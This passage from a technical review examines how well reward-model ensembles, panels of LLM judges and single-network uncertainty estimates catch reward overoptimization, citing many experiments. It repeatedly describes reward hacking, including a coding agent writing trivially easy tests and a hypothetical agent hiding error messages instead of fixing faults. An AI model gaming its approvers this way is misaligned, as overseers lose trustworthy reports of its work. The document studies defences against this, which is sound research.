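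$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)+2\,\mathbb E[V]^2}}$$

which is always below $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58. Rank correlation has no fixed ceiling of this kind, but it suffers from the same luck. If the true variance typically differed from its median by a factor of 2.7, perfect estimates would have a rank correlation with the squared error of only about 0.4. Gleave and Irving's measure of error behaves much like a squared error when it is small, so 0.36 could in principle be close to the best possible result. The failure of active learning suggests that it wasn't, though that evidence is indirect.

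They also suggest that ensembles of thousands might be good enough, based on the rise from 3 members to 42. Some of that rise probably came from measuring the variance more precisely. The typical error of a variance estimate is 100% with three members and 22% with 42, so there isn't much noise left to remove. Thousands of members would measure the private errors almost exactly but give no information about the shared error.

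### Why reward models extrapolate alike

Gleave and Irving suspect that the reward models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the network has already learned, but this also keeps the ensemble's members similar. Earlier work had mostly trained networks from scratch. Gleave and Irving report that Christiano and colleagues (2017) used a similar ensemble to choose comparisons for simulated robots and Atari games, and that it reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks. Eisenstein and colleagues' later comparison of seeds also fits this explanation, since separately pretrained reward models revealed more of each other's overrating.

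Different pretraining can't remove every shared error, however, because the members still learn from the same comparisons. Suppose the annotators saw pairs of summaries whose lengths differed by up to 20 words, and the longer one tended to be better. Five reward models each learn a fixed value per extra word: 0.046, 0.048, 0.050, 0.052 and 0.054 points. For a summary with 20 extra words, their scores average 1.0 with a spread of 0.06. For one with 200 extra words, they average 10 with a spread of 0.63. If extra words stop helping after 20, the true score is still 1, so the average is 9 points too high, and a penalty would have to multiply the spread by more than 14 to cover the error. The spread misses most of this error because the models differ only in the value they give each extra word, and they all assume that value applies at any length.

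Ensembles should do better with a feature that never varied in the comparisons. Training should change the weights on that feature very little, so each reward model stays close to its random starting weights and the models' scores differ. The ensemble loss in *RewardUQ* encourages this with a term that keeps each scoring layer near its starting weights. The scores will differ in this way only if the pretrained network represents the new feature separately. If it represents deleting a folder much like tidying one, every reward model built on it will score the deletion as tidying. An ensemble may therefore flag a new kind of action but miss an extreme version of something the annotators liked, such as the long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues' policies learned to write.

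Offline reinforcement learning researchers are often more optimistic. *UNIQ* (2026) describes ensemble spread as a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in regions that the training data did not cover, since spread is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. It attributes this to random initialization, which leads the networks to different solutions. Reward models share most of their starting weights, so this view is compatible with the less optimistic one. High spread shows only that an input is unfamiliar. The spread need not be as large as the error, and *UNIQ*'s own method adds a separate calibration step.

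A different kind of shared error affects approvers that have to predict what happens next. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate after each step of a solution how likely the final answer is to be correct. The steps are parts of a written response, but the judgement resembles the one an approver makes in MONA. Before calibration, nearly all of their errors were overestimates, partly because the models did not account for which language model would finish the solution and so overrated the chances of weak ones. A whole panel could make the same mistake without disagreeing, by approving an ambitious first step that the agent is unable to follow up.

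### Panels of prompted language models

Developers can also prompt existing language models to act as approvers, and can use models from different companies to avoid relying on one pretrained network. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often such models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither.

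Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to an approval score than a multiple-choice answer. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula above, even an unlimited number of approvers with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones. This probably overstates the problem, because the researchers measured every error against the same human ratings, so any flaw in a rating counts as an error shared by all the models.

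*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a more careful standard for correct answers, the majority view of 100 people. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of statements, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. In each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.9.

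Disagreement still helped identify mistakes. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and when they disagreed, the majority answer was wrong 36.9% of the time. Flagging every item with any disagreement would have caught 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but it would also have flagged 430 correct answers. That could be a useful filter for ordinary data. But if the judges had made their mistakes independently, their unanimous answers would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Training against such a panel would push an agent towards outputs like the other 29 mistakes, on which all nine judges agreed.

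Measured correlations vary widely between panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 0.21 for ten open-weight judges on 1,133 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.44 on items from the same benchmark. The newer study also found that using different model families, prompt styles and training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. According to the earlier table, a correlation of 0.21 would leave plenty of disagreement for a penalty to act on, while 0.44 is right at the point where the spread of five approvers begins to understate the error. The comparison is loose because both studies measured right and wrong verdicts, while the table assumes numerical scores.

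Disagreement may reveal less as models become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the answers of 130 language models overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models are all old by 2026 standards, so the study can't show whether the trend has continued.

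An approver can also share errors with the agent it judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). If an agent and its approvers are built on similar models, the mistakes the agent makes before any training against the approvers may already be the ones they are least likely to detect.

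*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average verdict of four models from different families, one of which was the learner itself. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. A disagreement penalty might have done better than an average, but using evaluators from different families was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

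### When people disagree

When human approvers give an action different scores, the reason may be ignorance, but it may also be inconsistency, where the same person would give a different score tomorrow. They may also fully understand the action and want different things.

Suppose a support agent proposes sending a customer a frank account of the company's mistake. Three approvers value openness and score this 2, and two worry about legal trouble and score it −1. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1.47. All five give a vague apology 0.3. The frank account has the higher average, but the vague apology has the higher minimum and the higher average minus one standard deviation. Nothing about the frank account is unfamiliar, and asking a hundred more people would leave the split roughly the same. The penalty suppresses the frank account because it is contested, and across many decisions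 it would favor actions that no approver strongly dislikes.

A developer might want to let a minority block actions it strongly objects to, and this is a defensible policy for an agent with real powers. But adopting it is a decision about whose values count, and it needs a justification other than caution about unfamiliar actions.

Stable disagreement of this kind is common even on simple questions. Kohli cites earlier research finding that people disagree systematically about whether one statement follows from another. At least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items in Kohli's sample, which was drawn equally from items with low, medium and high disagreement. Disagreement among the language models correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (rank correlation 0.30), so a panel of models is a poor way to find out which actions people would dispute.

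Whether human disagreement shows up as disagreement between reward models depends on how the developer builds the ensemble. If each model learns from a single annotator, differences in the annotators' values appear as spread in the scores. If every model learns from everyone's pooled labels, then with enough data they should all learn the same split and agree on a middling score. The form of the labels also matters. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard Bradley-Terry training records 51% and 99% preferences as the same label, which makes the reward model's uncertainty less reliable. They recommend labels that record how confident the annotator was.

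A developer can separate the causes of disagreement to some extent. Asking the same people to score the same action again shows how inconsistent they are, and averaging the repeated scores removes most of that noise. Giving them more information or more time should reduce any disagreement that comes from ignorance. Any disagreement that remains probably comes from a difference in values.

People also share errors. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that mostly copied the opening sentences of the article. The researchers attributed this to time pressure, which led annotators to prefer copied sentences as a quick way to be sure of accuracy. Because the annotators all used this shortcut, measuring how much they disagreed would have done little to reveal the problem.

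### Testing uncertainty on the agent's own actions

Most of these measurements use ordinary data, such as exam questions or summaries that nobody optimized against the approver. A trained agent proposes different actions, which training has selected for high scores. The better test is whether uncertainty predicts error on those actions.

Such a test needs an independent measure of each action's true value, for instance from a program that checks the result or from experts with plenty of time. For an agent that acts over many steps, the measure would also have to include the action's later effects, perhaps estimated by continuing the task from that point several times. Researchers would then calculate how much the approvers overrate or underrate each action, keeping the two errors separate because squared error counts them alike and training exploits only overrating. They would check whether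 uncertainty is higher for overrated actions, and how often the lowered score still exceeds the true value for the actions the agent most favors.

Researchers would need to keep testing how well disagreement predicts the reward models' errors as training goes on. Training against a pessimistic score steers the agent away from actions on which the models disagree, so the overrated actions that remain are increasingly those on which the models make the same mistake. A disagreement estimate that predicts errors well at the start could be useless by the end.

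Two experiments covered earlier each did part of this test, both for single responses. Coste and colleagues saw variance grow during training, which shows that disagreement rose, but not whether it rose on the overrated responses. Dai and colleagues checked a reward model's accuracy on responses collected during training, but they did not relate its errors to disagreement.

*POETS* comes closer to a good test because it has the essential feature of one: the trained policies produced the evaluated outputs themselves. Its ensemble consists of these policies, each of which implies a reward that is higher the more training has raised an output's probability. On benchmarks for designing molecules, the policies proposed candidates and a program supplied the true values. *POETS* compares the variance of the implied rewards for each candidate with the squared error of their average, and reports that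 the ensemble was well calibrated. But each output was a single response, and the method uses uncertainty to guide exploration rather than to lower scores. The result doesn't show how a fixed ensemble would perform if an agent trained against its pessimistic score for a long time.

Evidence on agent actions comes from robotics. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares several estimates of a robot policy's uncertainty with its success rate on simulated tasks. The best estimate had a rank correlation of 0.71 with failure, and ensembles of two did about as well as larger ones. This correlation is roughly double Gleave and Irving's, but averaging over whole tasks removes much of the luck that affects individual errors. The estimates also measure the policy's uncertainty about its own actions, and a policy can reliably carry out an action that its approvers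 wrongly rate as good.

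## Can uncertainty be estimated without a full ensemble?

Five separate reward models take five times the memory of one, and all of them have to stay loaded during reinforcement learning to score the policy's outputs. Several groups have therefore tried to estimate uncertainty with a single network. Some of their methods only reduce the resources an ensemble needs, so an error that all the members share still produces no disagreement. Others measure how far an action lies from the training data, which could expose even a shared error. All the experiments below concern single responses from language models, not an agent's actions.

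### Several heads on one network

In a reward model, a large network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the features, and a final layer, the head, turns the features into a score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) keep one network, attach three heads with different random starting weights, and use the lowest of the three scores. An extra head on a network with 4,096 features adds about 4,000 parameters, while an extra 7-billion-parameter reward model adds 7 billion.

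The experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, reward models of the same size and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Training against a single reward model led to overoptimization. Training against the three heads gave about the same gold score as training against three separate reward models. The heads needed only one pass through the comparisons, while the separate models had three.

It isn't obvious why the heads should disagree where disagreement would be useful. If the features are fixed, fitting a head is a convex problem, so heads trained on the same comparisons move towards the same weights on every feature the comparisons cover. Ahmed and colleagues also train the shared network and stop after one pass, so their heads may differ partly because training hasn't finished. They acknowledge that Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between error and disagreement in reward models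 of this kind. They hypothesize that this is because the earlier work used summaries, whereas theirs used more open-ended questions.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow more variety. An adapter leaves the network's weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads, three adapters and three separate reward models, all built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. In best-of-n with 50 to 200 candidates, the adapters and the separate models did best. In reinforcement learning, the separate models didn't fit in memory, and the adapters did best. On a set of multi-turn questions, the adapters scored 4.35 and the heads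 4.20, with margins of error of 0.12 and 0.10, so the adapters' lead is uncertain.

These results used the average of the members' scores. A lower confidence bound performed about the same, so the gain came from averaging, not from pessimism. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the training loss to make the adapters more diverse, then penalizes disagreement between them. More diversity helps only if the adapters' errors differ as well as their scores.

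### Measuring how much evidence supports a score

Training many heads is a roundabout way to learn how far a head's weights could move and still fit the data. For a linear head, a formula gives the answer directly. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use

$$U(e)=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}$$

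Here $e$ is the feature list of the response being scored, and the sum runs over every response in the reward model's training data, preferred or rejected. The small constant $\lambda$ ensures $M$ has an inverse, and $b$ sets the width of the margin. A developer can compute $M^{-1}$ once and reuse it for every response.

A case with two features shows how this works. Suppose that the first feature records how much an action edits a program and the second how much it changes the error messages. The training data contain 99 actions with features $(1,0)$ and three with $(0,1)$. With $\lambda=1$,

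$$M=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Action A from the earlier example, an ordinary small edit, has features $(1,0)$ and a margin of $0.1b$. Action C, which hides the error message and leaves the fault in place, has features $(0,2)$ and a margin of $b$. If the head's learned weights are 1 and 1.25, A scores 1 and C scores 2.5, as before. Subtracting the margins with $b=2$ gives 0.8 for A and 0.5 for C, so the agent prefers A.

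A penalty for disagreement could not have achieved this, because all five approvers scored C at about 2.5. They may have agreed only because they all fitted the same three examples. The margin depends on the number of examples, so with only three it stays wide even when the approvers agree.

But the calculation depends on the network's features. If the network represents hiding an error message as an unusually thorough repair, C's features might be $(2.5,0)$. Its score would still be 2.5, but its margin would be only 0.5, so it would beat A by 2.0 to 0.8.

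The formula also assumes that the true score is roughly linear in the features. In the earlier example of summaries, the reward models overrated 200 extra words by 9 points because they scored every extra word as an improvement. The margin for 200 extra words would be ten times the margin for 20, so it would cover the error only if the margin for 20 were at least 0.9 points.

A comparison is informative only about features on which its two candidates differ, which adding up individual responses also ignores. If annotators always compared summaries of equal length, $M$ would still grow in the direction of length, and the margin would shrink even though the comparisons gave no evidence about whether length matters. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao avoid this by building their matrix from the differences within each pair.

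Bayesian reward models, which put a probability distribution over the weights, lead to a similar formula. A Laplace approximation, for example, centers a Gaussian on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where a change would barely affect the fit to the data. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applied this to adapter weights, so that the estimate covers more of the network than the head, and used it to reduce overoptimization in best-of-n. The same paper proposes a reward model that updates its distribution over rewards from a few examples supplied at test time.

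### AdvPO

Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that the reward model's error is at most $U$ plus a constant, with high probability, if the network is infinitely wide and meets a technical condition. They drop the constant because it is the same for every response and so doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, though, the lowered score may exceed the true value. They choose $b$ by experiment rather than calculating it from the theorem, trying four values of $b^2$ from 1 to 15 and picking one that keeps uncertainty stable late in training and gives a high validation reward.

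Their first experiment comes close to the test proposed in the previous section, because the policy itself produced the responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from 13-billion-parameter gold models, ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and saved responses every ten steps. The margin $U$ grew with the gap between the learned and gold scores, both for assistant dialogues and for TL;DR summaries. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, chosen to take about the same memory, did worse. On TL;DR its disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and adding two more members didn't help.

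Using 2,000 examples, they also tried a Gaussian process, which estimates uncertainty from similarity to individual training examples. It worked about as well on the dialogues. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the learned and gold scores still agreed.

#### One worst case for the whole policy

AdvPO, the training method in the same paper, doesn't subtract $U$ from each response's score. It looks for the head weights $\phi$ that make the policy as a whole look worst, among all weights close enough to the trained ones $\hat\phi$:

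$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M\le b}\ g^{\top}\phi,\qquad g=\mathbb E_\pi[e]-\mathbb E_{\rm ref}[e]$$

The distance is $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top M v}$, so the weights may move further in directions that the data cover poorly. The vector $g$ is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a set of acceptable reference responses. AdvPO also includes the usual KL penalty, omitted here. The inner minimum has an exact solution:

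$$g^{\top}\hat\phi-b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}$$

Zhang, Ton and colleagues claim that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each response. The proof is the triangle inequality. If $g_y$ is the feature difference for a single response and $g$ is the average of these differences, then

$$\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}\ \le\ \mathbb E\sqrt{g_y^{\top}M^{-1}g_y}$$

Suppose that half of the policy's responses differ from the reference by $(0,1)$ and half by $(0,-1)$. Penalizing each response separately lowers the average score by $0.5b$, but AdvPO deducts nothing because the average difference is zero. This is reasonable for estimating average quality, since a wrong weight on the second feature would overrate one half by as much as it underrated the other.

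It is less reasonable when a single bad action does lasting damage. Under AdvPO, the deduction for a response with features $e$ is

$$\frac{b\,e^{\top}M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}}$$

which depends on what the policy does elsewhere. In the two-feature example, suppose the policy's average has moved one unit from the reference on the first feature, and C makes up a share $p$ of its actions. The reference responses contain nothing like C. The deduction for C is then $0.10b$ when $p$ is 1%, $0.71b$ at 10% and $0.98b$ at 50%, while a separate penalty for each action would always deduct $b$. With $b=2$, training keeps favouring C over A until C makes up about 14% of the policy's actions. AdvPO can stop a hack from taking over, but it does little against one that stays rare.

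#### How much of the gain comes from caution

In tests with human preference labels, Zhang, Ton and colleagues compared responses to 200 dialogue prompts and 100 TL;DR posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it called a tie. Cases that remained unresolved counted as ties.

| AdvPO against | Dialogues: won, lost | TL;DR: won, lost |
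|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| Same uncertainty estimate, penalty on each response | 36.0%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |
| Three smaller reward models, penalty on each response | 43.0%, 30.5% | 77%, 20% |
| Five adapters, penalty on each response | 65.5%, 19.0% | 84%, 16% |

On TL;DR, much of AdvPO's advantage comes from the reference responses. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full version by 74% to 17%. The full version leads ordinary PPO by 57 points, but it leads PPO with the same kind of help (the second row) by only 16. This smaller lead isolates the effect of caution. On either dataset alone, a lead of that size is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the two together are more convincing.

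The estimate was useful without AdvPO as well. Subtracting it from each response's score beat PPO by 50% to 30% on TL;DR.

The adapters did surprisingly badly, given the results of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. A possible reason is that they first trained the whole network to predict rewards, after finding that adapters alone performed poorly.

### Turning curiosity into caution

Yu, Wu and Block's method doesn't need the reward model's training data. It borrows from research on exploration, where a small network predicts some features of each situation and the agent gets a bonus when the prediction is poor, because a poor prediction suggests that the situation is new. Yu, Wu and Block turn this curiosity bonus into a penalty, which they call caution.

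They freeze the reward model and take the features $T(y)$ that one of its inner layers computes for a response $y$. A second network, the predictor $P$, learns to reproduce those features on ordinary responses. It should then predict well on similar responses and badly on unusual ones, so its squared error can lower the score:

$$\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\|P(y)-T(y)\|^2$$

Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels. Yu, Wu and Block trained the predictor on up to 5,000 responses that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then applied best-of-n to GSM8K's test questions and, without retraining the predictor, to the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500 and to BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

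The table gives the share of correct answers, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512, the largest number they tried.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

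The paper reports relative gains on GSM8K of 4.2% over the reward model's best accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy. The 15.5% figure compares the combined method's best accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at 512 candidates. When both use 512 candidates, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13.4% in relative terms. The paper also describes accuracy as rising steadily with more candidates, but the combined method's accuracy ends 1.5 points below its peak.

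On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical response worked better than combining typicality with a reward score that had become misleading. This is good evidence that unusual responses were often wrong, but it doesn't show that penalizing them can make up for a bad reward model. On BigBench-Hard, the combined method still scored 7.5 points lower with 512 candidates than at its best.

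Some of the gain comes from answer formatting. The model was prompted to put its final number after a marker, and most ordinary responses did so. In one problem about loan interest, a long solution left out the marker and gave $105 instead of $106. The reward model scored it highly and caution scored it low. Yu, Wu and Block acknowledge that caution filters out wrongly formatted answers, which a few lines of code could also do.

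Two further experiments show that the predictor needs careful design. When it had to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same experiment. Larger predictors reproduced the features with about half the error, but their final accuracy was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones. A predictor that is too accurate also succeeds on unfamiliar responses, leaving no error to penalize. A developer without an answer key would find it hard to tell which predictor to use.

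All of these results come from best-of-n sampling. A policy trained against the penalty for a long time could learn to produce bad responses that the predictor happens to reproduce well.

### Distance in compressed features

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the features before measuring distance. Their reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers. Training favours numbers that predict the annotators' preferences and penalizes keeping any other information about the response. This is meant to discard properties that merely correlated with good responses.

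They then take the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its responses' compressed features. A new response with features $s$ gets the score

$$r-\gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single feature is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Miao and colleagues show that the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning in the compressed features.

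Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify hacked responses by looking for common patterns of reward hacking. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the hacked responses lay much further from the mean than the normal ones. However, they did not find this pattern in the features of an ordinary reward model. This seems to conflict with AdvPO and caution, which both rely on ordinary features. But the studies looked for different things, since GPT-4 picked out recognizable hacks while Zhang, Ton and colleagues measured the gap to a gold score.

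Policies trained with the distance penalty also did well against policies trained on ensembles, with GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama 2 on helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with the penalty won 45.5% of comparisons against one trained on an ensemble's minimum and lost 16.7%. But a policy trained on the compressed reward model without the penalty did almost as well, winning 44.0% and losing 17.7%. In direct comparisons, the policy with the penalty beat the one without it narrowly on helpfulness (28.2% to 24.2%) and by more on harmlessness (39.2% to 16.3%).

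This distance is measured from the old policy's responses, not from the comparisons that annotators judged, so an action that the old policy often took would count as familiar even if no annotator had assessed it. Caution has the same limitation because its predictor learns from the language model's own responses.

### Scores with a built-in variance, and pessimistic fine-tuning

Some reward models output a distribution for each response, typically a mean and a variance. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* describes designs by Lou and colleagues (2025) that combine such outputs with an ensemble, and reports that the designs improved both benchmark results and the trained policies. They include an ensemble because the predicted variance mostly captures label noise (aleatoric uncertainty).

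Suppose the scores of two responses follow independent bell curves. The chance that annotators prefer A to B is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. A lead of 1 with both variances at 0.5 gives 84%, and so does a lead of 2 with both variances at 2. The labels for one pair therefore can't determine its variances, and the network has to infer them from patterns across many pairs. For an unfamiliar response the variance is an extrapolation, just like the mean, and it can be far too small.

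In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a reward model to give pessimistic scores, a method they call PET. They then train a policy on those scores with no KL penalty or other restraint. They report that, on the TL;DR summarization dataset, the policy wrote good summaries even though it had moved far from the dataset's distribution. If the result holds more widely, a developer would need neither an ensemble nor a separate uncertainty estimate during policy training. The result comes from a single summarization task, however, and an agent's actions can go wrong in many more ways than a summary can.

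### Would any of them catch an error that every member makes?

Action C is the hard case for an ensemble, and the methods differ in how they would treat it.

| Method | What lowers the score | Would it catch C? |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads or adapters | Disagreement between their scores | No |
| Last-layer or Bayesian estimate | Too little training data with similar features | Yes, if the features separate C from ordinary repairs |
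| AdvPO | The policy's average shift towards poorly covered features | Only once C is common, and on the same condition |
| Caution | Features that the predictor reproduces badly | Probably, if ordinary responses contain nothing like C |
| Mahalanobis penalty | Distance from the old policy's responses | Yes, if compression keeps what makes C unusual |
| Predicted variance | The network's own estimate of noise | Not reliably |
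| PET | Fine-tuning towards pessimistic scores | Possibly, if fine-tuning lowers scores for actions like C |

None of the experiments above isolates responses that every ensemble member overrated, so the last column is based mainly on how the methods work. The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues, who found on TL;DR that the last-layer margin rose as overrating increased, but the disagreement of a small ensemble did not. However, the ensemble's members were weaker models, which may explain part of the difference.

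Measuring distance therefore adds information that measuring disagreement does not, but both fail when the pretrained network represents a hidden error and a fixed one in the same way.

### Where distance misleads

An unfamiliar action can be excellent. Suppose action D replaces a confusing error message with one that identifies the fault. Its true value is 3, but it has the same features as C, $(0,2)$, so it gets the same lowered score of 0.5 and loses to the ordinary edit. Separating C from D would require new labels for actions of this kind, and the network would have to learn to represent the two differently.

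Xu and colleagues' result suggests that this problem arises in practice, since their policy produced good summaries far from the data. Yu, Wu and Block's proof avoids the problem by assuming a simplified setting. The reward model is exactly right about familiar features, and unfamiliar features have no effect on true quality, so an action's new features can never make it better.

Bad responses can also resemble the training data. The policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained wrote far too many lists, but each list resembles many in the human-labelled data, so a penalty on individual responses would be small. AdvPO's penalty might reflect the change in the average, but it would also be small because the data cover lists well.

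Typical mistakes are even harder to catch. If a language model usually makes the same error on a certain kind of problem, a response with that error is typical, and a cautious score will rank it above an unusual correct one. The trivially easy tests that Farquhar and colleagues' coding agent learned to write look like thousands of ordinary tests, so an approver can recognize the hack only by working out which faults the tests would miss.

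## What does pessimism cost in task performance?

Pessimism reduces performance in three ways. Agents avoid good actions for which the approvers have little training data, learning stalls because nobody labels these actions, and running several approvers uses extra computation. The experiments below all concern single responses from language models, not an agent's actions.

### Rejecting a good unfamiliar action

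Take an unfamiliar action that is truly worth 1.5 and a familiar one that is truly worth 1.0. The approvers' average scores are exactly right, but their uncertainty (as a standard deviation) is 1.0 for the unfamiliar action and 0.1 for the familiar one. If the developer subtracts $c$ standard deviations, the worse action wins when

$$1.5-c<1.0-0.1c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c>\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx0.56$$

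With $c=1$, the setting Eisenstein and colleagues used, the better action scores 0.5 and the other scores 0.9, so the agent loses half a point of true value. A variance penalty rejects the better action once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.505, so the agent would still choose it, by a narrow margin, at the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n.

But the developer can't know that the 1.5 is accurate, so whether the penalty is a mistake depends on how good the agent's unfamiliar actions usually are. If their true values follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and a standard deviation of 1, and the approvers' errors have the same spread, an unfamiliar action that scores 1.5 is worth $(1.5+m)/2$ on average. If $m$ is 0, that is 0.75, and the agent should take the familiar action. If $m$ is 1, it is 1.25, and rejecting the unfamiliar action loses 0.25 on average. The break-even point is $m=0.5$,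 but the penalty doesn't change with $m$ because it depends only on the approvers' uncertainty.

Pessimism therefore reduces performance most when the agent is more capable than the people or models whose work makes up the approvers' training data. More of its unfamiliar actions will be good, and its best actions are likely to be unfamiliar. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model that generates millions of ideas, one of them ingenious. People who could not have thought of that idea might still recognize it, since rating is easier than inventing. But a pessimistic reward model trained on ordinary ideas could give it a low score before any person saw it. However, a more capable agent is also better at finding actions that the approvers overrate, which is a reason for caution.

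### Behavior-supported regularization

A disagreement penalty can also distort choices between familiar actions. If one action is worth 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and another is worth 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting one standard deviation gives the first a score of 0.7 and the second a higher score of 0.9. In March 2025, Dai and colleagues published behavior-supported regularization, which they designed to lower the value of unfamiliar actions only.

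The method works on tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time. In addition to the usual score, the reward model outputs the probability of each possible next token, which it learns from the responses in its preference data. A token counts as supported if this probability is above 1 in 10,000. Predicting these probabilities adds very little memory or computation.

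During reinforcement learning, a separate value network predicts the final score of a partly written response. Behavior-supported regularization changes what that network learns. In the notation used earlier for Conservative Q-Learning, the value of writing token $a$ after the text $s$ becomes

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big]&\text{if }\pi_\beta(a\mid s)>0\\[2pt]Q_{\min}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

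where $\pi_\beta$ is the next-token probability in the preference data, $s'$ is the text with the new token added, and $Q_{\min}$ is a floor below every possible value. In practice, the threshold of 1 in 10,000 replaces zero, and the floor in the main experiments was −15.

Dai and colleagues prove that these values never exceed the ordinary ones. Once the policy stops choosing unsupported tokens, the values of supported tokens equal the ordinary ones exactly, and training improves the policy until it is the best, according to the reward model, of those that use only supported tokens. The reward model still scores some responses wrongly even when they contain only supported tokens.

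The method had the highest gold scores in the experiments described earlier, but those scores don't measure how much quality each policy kept in the view of a different judge. To measure this, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and asked GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies with the starting policy. The table shows how often each policy won.

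| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a single reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with an ensemble's minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Behavior-supported regularization | 57.5% | 61.5% |

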